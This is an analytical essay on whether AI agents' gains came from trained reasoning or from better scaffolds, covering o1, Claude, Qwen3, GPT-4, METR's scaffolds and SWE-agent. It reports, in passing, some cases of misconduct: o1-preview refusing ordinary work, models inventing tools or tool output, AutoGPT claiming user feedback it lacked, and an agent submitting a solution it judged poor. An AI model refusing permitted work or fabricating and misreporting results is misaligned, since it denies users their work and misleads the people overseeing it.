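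In OpenHands, o1 seems to have stopped too soon. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) reports that o1's runs averaged about 15 steps, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Efficiency is an unlikely explanation for the short runs, since o1's success rate was 16%. Half of the failed o1 runs that METR studied also ended prematurely.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked more closely at how reasoning models behave in OpenHands. They read runs on SWE-bench Verified and noticed three habits, in all of which the model relied on predictions it could have tested. Some models kept planning and hardly acted. Some issued a series of commands at once, assuming that each would work, without waiting for the result of the first. Others ended the task because they predicted that their solution would work or that the problem could not be solved.

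Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each run from 0 to 10 for this tendency, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of four human experts. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and non-reasoning models 2.2, and models with higher ratings fixed fewer issues. Failure could be causing the tendency rather than resulting from it, since a model that is failing for some other reason may fall back on planning. But the habits are a plausible side effect of training on mathematics problems, which the model has to solve without consulting anything.

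Changing how o1 issued its commands raised its score by almost 19 points, more than replacing GPT-4o with o1 did in any of the three scaffolds above. When o1 had to write its commands as ordinary text, as GPT-4 had in AutoGPT, it fixed 29.1% of the issues. With OpenAI's built-in function calling, it fixed 47.7%, close to the 49.0% that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, and its average overthinking rating fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

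Cuadron and colleagues doubted that function calling explained all of this, because it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Even so, o1 scored 16%, 29% and 48% on a single benchmark in different versions of the same scaffold. Because the scores varied so much, one score for o1 as an agent is a poor measure of how much its reasoning helped.

Some later models still depended on the scaffold, as o1 had. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve small language models by training them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 20.2% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, but 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, so a strong model doesn't have to depend on one scaffold.

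### What a swap changes besides reasoning

Replacing GPT-4o with o1 changes more than the agent's reasoning. The two models may have learned from different text, and they certainly went through different post-training, some of it unrelated to reasoning. For instance, o1-preview scored lower on some of OpenAI's tasks because it often refused to build a copy of OpenAI's own API. Such refusals lower a model's score but don't show how well it reasons. Comparing one model with its thinking on and off avoids most of these problems, but o1 had no setting to turn thinking off.

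Engineers had designed most of the scaffolds around earlier models, which put o1 at a disadvantage. But METR and the two institutes then made special adjustments for o1, which favoured it. METR, for example, compared its adapted o1-preview agent with Claude in an ordinary scaffold. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Despite these problems, the swaps are reasonable evidence that trained reasoning helped agents. The o1 models beat GPT-4o in most of the tests, including several in which they chose their own actions, despite having little training in tool use. The case that agents needed trained reasoning is weaker, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good an agent as o1 in late 2024, and sometimes a better one. Anthropic had evidently found another way to make a capable agent.

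The compounding formula may explain why better reasoning made so little difference in some scaffolds. An agent that ruined many of its steps with badly formed commands would still fail at long tasks, even if it made no reasoning errors.

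## Switching a model's thinking on and off

Running one model on the same tasks with its thinking on and then off is the cleanest way to find out what thinking adds to an agent. The o1 models did not allow this, but in February 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a model that did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer almost immediately or first write a long chain of thought, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Developers can cap this thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. The Chinese company Alibaba included a similar switch in its Qwen3 models, which anyone can download.

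The effect of thinking depended heavily on the task. It helped most when an agent had to apply complicated rules or plan a search. It helped less than one might expect in programming, and it made small models worse when they only had to pick suitable tools from a large catalogue.

### Applying complicated rules

Tau-bench tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a long written policy. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the benchmark's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, each run five times.

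Besides extended thinking, Anthropic tried giving the model a "think" tool. When the model called the tool with a thought, the scaffold only added the thought to the log, much as ReAct did in 2022. The main difference was that extended thinking came before the model began its response, while the think tool let the model stop partway through to consider what another tool had just returned.

| Set-up | Airline, average success | Airline, tasks solved in all five runs | Retail, average success | Retail, tasks solved in all five runs |
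|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 33.2% | 10% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool, plus a prompt with examples | 58.4% | 34% | – | – |

(The text of Anthropic's post gives 37.0% and 57.0% for the lowest and highest airline averages, and doesn't explain why its table differs.)

Extended thinking raised the airline score by eight percentage points, or 20 more successes in 250 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. On the retail tasks, it made no real difference, with seven fewer successes in 575 runs. Anthropic says the airline tasks gained more because the airline's policy is harder to apply than the shop's.

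The prompt with examples made a much bigger difference than extended thinking. It contained instructions to list the rules that applied to a request, check that Claude had all the information it needed, and confirm that the planned action was allowed. In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a flight, and Claude was to check whether the customer had booked within the last 24 hours, then the ticket class and insurance, and then whether the customer had already flown any part of the journey. With this prompt, Claude solved 17 airline tasks in all five runs, up from five. With the think tool but without the prompt, it still solved only five.

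So Claude gained more from guidance on what to think about than from just having the chance to think. But Anthropic did not test the prompt without the think tool, or together with extended thinking. The checklist might have worked almost as well in an agent that wrote down no thoughts.

Examples in a prompt can also raise a score by revealing tasks from the test. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its public leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's file of examples contained test tasks. There is no sign that Anthropic's prompt did, but its examples covered the same airline rules as the test, so the gain may be smaller where nobody has written such examples.

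Anthropic adds in a footnote that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, also improved with the same setup, though it gives no figures. Developers could therefore have gotten some of this benefit before hybrid models existed by adding a short tool definition and a page of instructions.

Claude 4, released in May 2025, fixed the timing problem because it could call tools during extended thinking and so think about each result as it arrived. Anthropic later added a note to its post recommending extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases. The airline results may therefore understate how much extended thinking helps newer models. Claude 4's tau-bench scores don't show whether this is true, because *Introducing Claude 4* gives them only with extended thinking on. For those tests, Anthropic also changed the prompt to encourage the model to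 write down its thoughts, and raised the step limit from 30 to 100.

### Fixing software

Anthropic's best-known agent scores came from models with extended thinking switched off. With it off, Claude Opus 4 fixed 72.5% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 72.7%, both using a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor. Opus 4 also scored 43.2% without extended thinking on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line.

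Anthropic says it reported whichever score was higher, with or without extended thinking. For these two tests, it published only scores without thinking. If its statement is literally true, thinking did not improve either result, but it may have made no difference or made the results much worse. On AIME, the mathematics competition, Anthropic's highest scores came with thinking on, and Opus 4 scored only 33.9% without it. A model could need a long chain of thought for exam problems and still fix software well without one.

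Anthropic gained more from repeated attempts. It had each model try an issue several times, discarded the attempts that broke existing tests, and used another model to choose among the rest. This extra computation, none of it extended thinking, raised Opus 4's score to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's to 80.2%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are similar but harder to interpret. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that the model fixed 70.3% of the issues without extended thinking, compared with 49.3% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on high effort and 49.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The 70.3% came from a set-up with extra computing power, and Anthropic reports 62.3% for its standard set-up. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic also left out 11 of the 500 issues when it tested this model. Even at 62.3%, Claude without extended thinking scored well above both reasoning models.

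Claude 3.7 could still write down its thoughts during this test, because Anthropic had put a version of the think tool in the scaffold. In a comparison of 30 samples with the tool and 144 without, it raised the score by 1.6% on average, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 4 did better without the tool. In all of these tests, a model running "without extended thinking" did not produce a long chain of thought first, but it could still write short thoughts between commands.

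A likely reason long thinking adds so little here is that a programming agent can find things out by trying them. Running a test takes seconds and gives a reliable answer, whereas a prediction of its result may be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues had found that reasoning models were especially prone to relying on such predictions.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models on a range of agent tasks in shared scaffolds, compared levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort often failed to raise accuracy. But some of its tests are small. Its version of SWE-bench Verified has 50 issues, so failing one more issue lowers the score by two percentage points, and a drop of that size means little by itself. The scaffold could matter far more than the effort. Princeton HAL's *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)* lists 64.2% on GAIA in one scaffold and 35.8% in another, both on high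 effort.

### Planning a search

The strongest evidence that thinking helps agents comes from small models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, both as a single agent that did everything itself and as an orchestrator that divided up the question and passed parts of it to three sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The orchestrator and sub-agents were copies of the same model, and the researchers could switch thinking on separately for each.

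The table gives the share of correct answers on 165 questions from GAIA and 60 AIME problems.

| Arrangement | Thinking | GAIA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Off | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| One agent | On | 21.8% | 40.0% |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | Off | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% |
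| Orchestrator and sub-agents | On for all | 24.8% | 55.0% |

Compared with no thinking, the system answered 17 more GAIA questions when thinking was on only for the orchestrator, and five more when it was on only for the sub-agents. Thinking evidently helped more with deciding what to look for than with carrying out the search. Turning it on for the orchestrator could also make up for weak sub-agents. With sub-agents of only 1.7 billion parameters, the score stayed at 23.0% if the orchestrator's thinking was on, but fell from 12.7% to 7.9% if it was off.

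Thinking also saved work. Żywot and colleagues found that a thinking orchestrator took an average of 2.0 turns per question instead of 3.6, and made 1.1 tool calls instead of 2.7. These savings nearly offset the time spent thinking, so each question took only 0.6 seconds longer. Letting the sub-agents think added 6.1 seconds, because they thought at every call.

The reasoning models that Cuadron and colleagues studied also acted less, but they did worse, probably because the tasks were different. On GAIA, one well-chosen search can replace several vague ones, but in a software task, an agent that skips a test run may never discover that its repair doesn't work.

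Thinking helped a larger model less. Qwen3-32B, working alone with the same tools, answered four more GAIA questions with thinking on, raising its score from 20.6% to 23.0%. Thinking improved these weak agents, but none of them came near the benchmark threshold. GPT-4.1, a stronger model with a better scaffold, reached it on GAIA without trained reasoning.

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied what a searching agent needs to think about. They hid the facts of school maths problems in a database, so that an agent saw only the question and had to search for the numbers. They ran each model three times on 100 of these problems. Three open models became only slightly more accurate when they were told to keep searching whenever they tried to stop. Instructing models to think more, or giving them a thinking tool, helped in most cases.

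The more accurate models in this test were also more likely to return to a line of search they had left earlier, probably after detecting that their current approach wasn't working. This correlation doesn't prove that going back caused the better answers, but adding a tool that encouraged models to revisit earlier searches also tended to improve accuracy. None of this required switching on a trained thinking mode, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of prompted reasoning than for that of trained reasoning.

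### Picking a tool

Choosing the right tool is a smaller task than planning a whole search, and thinking hurt performance on it. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) used StableToolBench, which has 765 requests and a catalogue of more than 16,000 tools. For example, one user wants to plan a diving holiday in Thailand, which requires one tool that lists dive sites and another that finds accommodation. The model searches the catalogue, receives five descriptions at a time, and can search up to eight times before it names the tools it would use.

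The main measure, F1, combines the share of necessary tools that the model named with the share of named tools that were necessary. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns show how often the model named exactly the necessary tools.

| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Exact set, thinking off | Exact set, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 | 18.2% | 16.1% |
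| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 | 24.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 | 17.8% | 15.2% |

All three models did worse overall with thinking on. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning led the models to read too much into requests and so search for the wrong things. The drop for Qwen3.6-27B is so large that it may also have a technical cause, such as long thoughts using up the space allowed for a reply. In the hardest group of requests, which combine tools from different categories, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with thinking on, but the other two models still did worse.

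Dai and colleagues also trained two small models to write a short plan before each search. This lowered F1 from 0.513 to 0.462 for one model and from 0.531 to 0.496 for the other, although the second named exactly the right set slightly more often. They found that many of the plans only reworded the request. The training had rewarded good searches and choices, but not good plans.

This fits Anthropic's observation that its think tool gave no improvement when Claude needed only one tool call or several independent ones. StableToolBench requests need an average of 2.35 calls, and the models in this test only had to name the tools without calling them. They therefore never had to recover from a failed call or deal with an earlier mistake, the situations where thinking ought to be most useful.

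### Inventing tools

Sometimes a model should not call any tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions written for 296 tools, such as one about the current time in a particular village, and withheld the tool that each question needed. The model had no tools in one version of the test and a single irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it could not answer. Another model counted how often the tested model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

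| Model | Condition | Errors with no tools | Errors with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to use tools without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to think, then use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

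Switching thinking on made errors more common in both Qwen3 models, but the only large difference came when Qwen3-8B was given an irrelevant tool. Training had a far greater effect. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks, differing only in whether the model had to think before it acted. After training, the version that had to think invented or misused a tool almost every time. Training on school maths problems, with no tools involved, also made these errors more common.

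An agent that makes up a tool's output repeats one of AutoGPT's worst faults, which was reporting feedback from users it did not have. If reasoning training encourages this, it could make an agent less reliable in this respect while improving it in others. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate multi-turn tool-use test from 13.6% to 23.5%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself is the most likely cause of the extra errors, but the version that had to think also learned much more from its training. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version's reached only 0.28. Errors increased as training went on, so the thinking version may have made more of them partly because it had changed more. Both versions were also small models. Practice at tool tasks does little to teach a model when to decline one, but companies that train agents can include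 tasks in which the right answer is to stop.

### What the model keeps when thinking is off

Claude 3.7 and Qwen3 keep the effects of their reasoning training when thinking is switched off. The switch changes whether the model writes a long chain of thought, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. If reinforcement learning on hard problems taught Claude to check its work, it may still run a test before submitting a repair, even without a long chain of thought. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off therefore measures how much thinking helps during a run, not how much the model gained from being trained to reason.

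This weakens an otherwise strong argument that reasoning models weren't needed. With its thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 72.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, far above the benchmark threshold, but it was still a reasoning model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower but is better evidence, because it had no thinking mode.

Comparing a model with its thinking on and off could also exaggerate the advantage of a reasoning model over a good non-reasoning one. A model that has learned to solve problems through long chains of thought may do worse without them than a model that learned to manage with short ones.

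To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to give two copies of one model the same tasks and the same amount of training, train only one to think at length, and then test both with thinking on and off. Yin and colleagues came close with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The version that had to think gained about four times as much reward from training as the other, which suggests that thinking can make practice with tools far more productive. But it was also thinking when they measured its reward. Without its score with thinking off, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better training and how much from thinking during the measurement.

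Anthropic has published no such comparison for Claude. Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.0% in October 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025, with extended thinking turned off in the newer model. Reasoning training could still have contributed to that rise. Practice on software tasks could have too, since Anthropic said it had developed its reasoning models with less emphasis on competition problems and more on the kind of work its customers do.

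## Keeping the model and changing the software around it

If early agents failed because their scaffolds were poor, a better scaffold should have made the same model capable. Several researchers tested this by keeping one version of GPT-4 and changing only the software around it, the reverse of putting o1-preview into Devin. Better software helped, and AutoGPT's scaffold was worse than a very simple one. But on realistic tasks, no scaffold in these tests brought GPT-4 to the benchmark threshold of about half.

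### GPT-4 in METR's scaffolds

The most useful test is one that METR published in March 2024. It had 195 tasks that METR expected to be moderately easy, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, solving programming puzzles and answering some of GAIA's questions. METR built four scaffolds, which roughly followed a year of its own work on agents:

- Basic: a short prompt and two tools, a command line and Python. The model writes its commands as ordinary text.
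- Chat: the same idea, using OpenAI's chat format and function calling.
- All tools: web browsing, image viewing, file editing and tools for structured reasoning, with adjusted prompts and fewer ways to break.
- All tools with a reward model: the model proposes eight actions at every step, and another version of it, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picks the best.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
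|---|---|---|
| Raw model, trained only to predict text | Basic | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | All tools with a reward model | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score by about 25 percentage points in an unchanged scaffold, which is comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. A year of METR's own improvements added eight points, which was not statistically significant. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 15 points.

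METR also adapted the August 2023 version of AutoGPT to its own system and ran it with the same model. It did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold. So did a LangChain version of ReAct, even though METR had replaced the ReAct agent's command tools because it performed very poorly when a command ran too long or printed too much. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or software can easily make an agent worse by accident.

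So AutoGPT's scaffold held GPT-4 back, as its GAIA scores had suggested. But even with the best software METR could build, GPT-4 would still have failed about three in five moderately easy tasks. AutoGPT's first users also had the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which was earlier than the June update METR tested.

The study probably overstates the effect of post-training somewhat. METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the raw model, and it chose some groups of tasks partly because an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo had already solved a few of them. The study may also understate what software could do, because METR tried a limited set of techniques, and 61% of the score came from question-answering and reasoning tasks. A scaffold designed for one kind of work might do better.

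### An interface designed for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed a scaffold for fixing software. On the 2,294 issues of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.31% when a search program picked relevant files and the model had to write a fix straight away. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the same model fixed 12.47%, almost ten times as many.

SWE-agent runs a ReAct loop on a Linux machine, with commands designed for a language model rather than for people. A search returns at most 50 results and prompts the model for a narrower query if there are more. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. The editor replaces a range of lines in one step, shows the result, and discards any edit that would introduce a serious syntax error.

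On a subset of 300 issues, Yang and colleagues also tested a plain loop with only the standard Linux commands:

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Issues fixed | Average cost per fixed issue |
|---|---|---|
| Search program, then one answer | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Plain loop, no worked example in the prompt | 7.3% | $0.79 |
| Plain loop with a worked example | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

More than half of the improvement came from simply letting the model run commands and see the results. METR's basic scaffold already did that, so the fair comparison with METR's study is the step from the plain loop to SWE-agent. That step added seven points, close to METR's eight, but the proportional gain was larger because the starting score was lower.

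The details of the interface also affected the score. It fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the special editor, and to 12.7% when the model was shown whole files instead of 100 lines. One search tool, modelled on those in human code editors, showed results one by one, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window. It fixed 12.0% of the issues with that tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

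The editor's syntax check, a few lines of ordinary software, made steps more reliable without any improvement in the model's reasoning. It helped with a problem that AutoGPT's users would have recognised, which was the agent's difficulty in recovering from a failed step. In just over half of all runs, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the check rejected. An attempt at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the first try had failed. Without the check, the overall score was 15.0%.

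Scaffolds could do more on much shorter tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo repaired 87.7% of a set of short, faulty Python programs, while an older version of GPT-4 had repaired 47.0% on its own. This test is far easier than SWE-bench, where the model has to find the fault in a large project.

### Gains without expensive retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, that what happens after a model's initial training is important. To compare techniques that different researchers had tested on different benchmarks, they converted each gain into computing power. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with a technique as a model trained with *C*′ performs without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance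 on that benchmark as much as using five times the training computation would have.

Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. For agents, they estimated a gain of more than 10 from LATS, a scaffold that searches through alternative solutions to short programming problems. LATS costs about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt.

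This seems to contradict METR's finding that scaffolds helped only a little, but LATS relies on submitting several solutions and getting feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. Most jobs don't allow it either, since a client who asks for a website, for example, will not usually review 20 attempts.

Several of the large gains also came from training. Teaching a model to use a web browser improved its score on a question-answering benchmark as much as increasing its training compute more than 13-fold would have, at about 0.01% of the cost of the original training. Post-training a model to follow instructions was worth a more than 3,900-fold increase at that skill. These results show that companies could improve models cheaply, but they support the training explanation at least as much as the scaffold explanation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little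 confidence in any single estimate.

### Memory, tool calls and price from 2023 to 2025

Scaffolds improved partly because engineers learned how to build them and partly because the underlying models and services changed. The largest change was in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Epoch AI found that the longest windows grew about 30-fold per year from mid-2023.

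A long context window is of little use if the model overlooks most of what is in it, so Epoch AI also estimated how long the input could be before each model's accuracy fell below 80% on two long-context tests.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 8,000, or 32,000 in a larger version | – |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | – |
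| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 200,000 | 3,700 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,900 |

GPT-4.1 had five times o3's context window, but its usable length on these tests was about a fiftieth of o3's. The models that did best were reasoning models. Epoch AI also lists three Claude models twice, once with the label "8k", which appears to mean an allowance of 8,000 tokens for thinking. The runs with that label had usable lengths four to five times as long as the runs without it. If the label does mean that, some of the apparent improvement in memory in the agents of 2025 came from reasoning, and the two explanations for AutoGPT's failures are harder to separate.

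An agent could still work with a short usable length. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the benchmark threshold on SWE-bench Verified with a usable length of only about 3,700 tokens by this measure. An agent can search for what it needs and read a small part of a project at a time.

As context windows grew, programmers no longer needed anything like AutoGPT's database of past steps. SWE-agent kept the last five results in full and cut each older one to a single line. This worked slightly better than keeping everything, solving 18.0% of tasks rather than 15.0%. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, adds every step to one growing record. However, *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models got worse as their input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. The three researchers' employer, Chroma, sells databases for retrieving text and so benefits from this finding.

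Structured tool calls had dealt with badly formatted replies since June 2023. They helped o1 a great deal in OpenHands, but mini-SWE-agent at first worked without them, extracting commands from the model's ordinary text. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that scores from mini-SWE-agent's newer version, which uses tool calls, may not be comparable with the older ones. Small differences in how a scaffold connects to a model can still lower scores substantially. Epoch AI cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

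Running an agent also became much cheaper. Xiao estimated that 50 steps of AutoGPT cost $14.40, or about 29 cents per step. The typical successful SWE-agent run with GPT-4 Turbo cost $1.21 and took 12 steps, or about 10 cents per step. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell roughly tenfold per year. At that rate, AutoGPT's $14.40 task would have cost about 14 cents two years later.

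Speed is harder to compare because both the tasks and the models changed. In 2023, AutoGPT averaged 7.6 minutes on GAIA's easiest questions. Five recent models running in a plain ReAct loop averaged 2.5 minutes on the next level of difficulty (Starace, 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*).

High prices were a good reason to stop using AutoGPT, but they probably don't explain why it failed. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. SWE-agent had a limit of $4 per issue, and 93% of its successful runs ended before reaching it, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much. Unlimited money in 2023 would have bought more steps from GPT-4, but those steps would seldom have led to a finished task. By 2026 METR was giving agents 8 million or 16 million tokens per task.

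### Scaffolds for recent models

Three comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about how much scaffolds still matter.

In February, METR tested whether its plain scaffolds had made its time horizon estimates too short. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold METR had first built for o1-preview. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, which tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, as BabyAGI did in 2023. Claude Code can also start other agents to search code or plan.

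To judge the difference, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The product scaffolds had some odd effects. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although the test had no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Companies design these products for people who check in and reply, so a test without people may underestimate what the products can do.

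Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different conclusion using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models in several scaffolds. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the predictions more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed.

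Starace ran a more controlled test in June, comparing three scaffolds with five models on GAIA's first two levels. The first was a plain ReAct loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, with the same model in all three roles. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out. On level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

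### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because the studies answered somewhat different questions. METR compared plain and elaborate scaffolds that all worked well. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks with one general scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. They point out that a different baseline would have produced different results. A poor scaffold can keep a model from using much of its ability, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4, but once a scaffold is adequate, further improvements may add little.

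The studies also treated cost differently. METR allowed so many tokens that a scaffold would lose little by wasting them. Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy for a given price, so a wasteful scaffold looked bad even if it eventually found the right answers. That measure is sensible for a company paying the bills, but it is less useful for judging whether an agent can do a task at all.

The share of variation that a scaffold explains also depends on how much the models themselves vary. Gundlach and colleagues compared 18 advanced models, all post-trained. METR's 2024 study included a raw version of GPT-4 that completed only 5% of the tasks, and this large difference between models made the scaffold's effect look small.

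Starace's 28-point gap for Opus is the largest of ten, one for each model at each level. For GPT-5.5 the gaps were 4 and 6 points. The Opus figure leaves out runs that hit a technical fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two have different structures but helped Opus by similar amounts, as one would expect if their shared tools were responsible. Tools are part of the scaffold, so this would still be an effect of software, but not of better planning.

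Changing the scaffold has a moderate effect on programming agents. Epoch AI reports that it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models are more sensitive. Starace had predicted that weaker models would also be more sensitive on GAIA, but at level 2 the strongest Claude model gained the most.

### Software that imitated reasoning

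Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who helped develop o1, thinks that many scaffolds were a temporary substitute for reasoning. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, published in June 2025, Brown said that engineers had put a great deal of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models then did the same thing from a single question, and the added structure often made them worse. Brown expects better models to replace the scaffolds that people now build around reasoning models too: "the ideal harness is no harness". (A harness is another word for a scaffold.)

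AutoGPT fits the first part of this description, because its reply format made GPT-4 plan and criticise itself before every command. A reasoning model does much of that without being told. METR's reward-model scaffold imitated reasoning by having GPT-4 consider eight actions before taking one. It did not do far better than the basic scaffold, as it should have if software could fully replace trained reasoning. So Brown's argument, if right, somewhat supports the view that agents needed reasoning from the model itself.

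The best evidence that elaborate scaffolds became unnecessary comes from the SWE-agent team, which had built one. The team wrote that much of its earlier work on tools and special interfaces was "not needed at all" a year later, because models had become more capable. Its mini-SWE-agent has an agent program of about 100 lines, with the command line as its only tool. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it fixed 74% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Some of that score may come from the model having seen the answers, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. Even so, GPT-4 would very likely score far lower in the same program.

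But mini-SWE-agent's success doesn't show that reasoning made the old software unnecessary. SWE-agent's editor and search commands made up for GPT-4's clumsiness with ordinary Linux tools, which a model could overcome through practice. They did not imitate reasoning. Scaffolds also give a model access to things it cannot get by thinking, such as a web page or a test result. Brown accepted that o3 did not get very far in the video game Pokémon without a harness, and wanted to improve the model instead of building one.

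Starace's study offers some indirect support for Brown. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, so the planner and rater may have supplied some of the thinking that the models would otherwise have done themselves. On level 2, agents that hit a tool error went on to answer correctly 57% of the time with a planner and rater, and 38% of the time in the plain loop. Running the same comparison with reasoning on would show whether the advantage disappears. Starace originally planned to keep reasoning on, but decided against it because the costs were unpredictable.

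### A 2025 model in the original AutoGPT

The obvious remaining experiment is to run a recent model in the AutoGPT of April 2023, but nobody appears to have published measured results from doing so. The developers now call the original program AutoGPT Classic, describe it as a concluded experiment and no longer support it, so anyone who tried would first have to repair it.

If a 2025 model did well in AutoGPT's original software, that software alone could not explain the failures of 2023, and GPT-4's limitations would account for most of them. If the model did badly there but well in a plain loop, the software would have held back almost any model, and AutoGPT's failures would be poor evidence about what GPT-4 lacked. Mini-SWE-agent suggests that recent models can work with very crude software. But it keeps the full record of a run, whereas AutoGPT relied on summaries, so a recent model running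 in AutoGPT might still lose track of what it had done.

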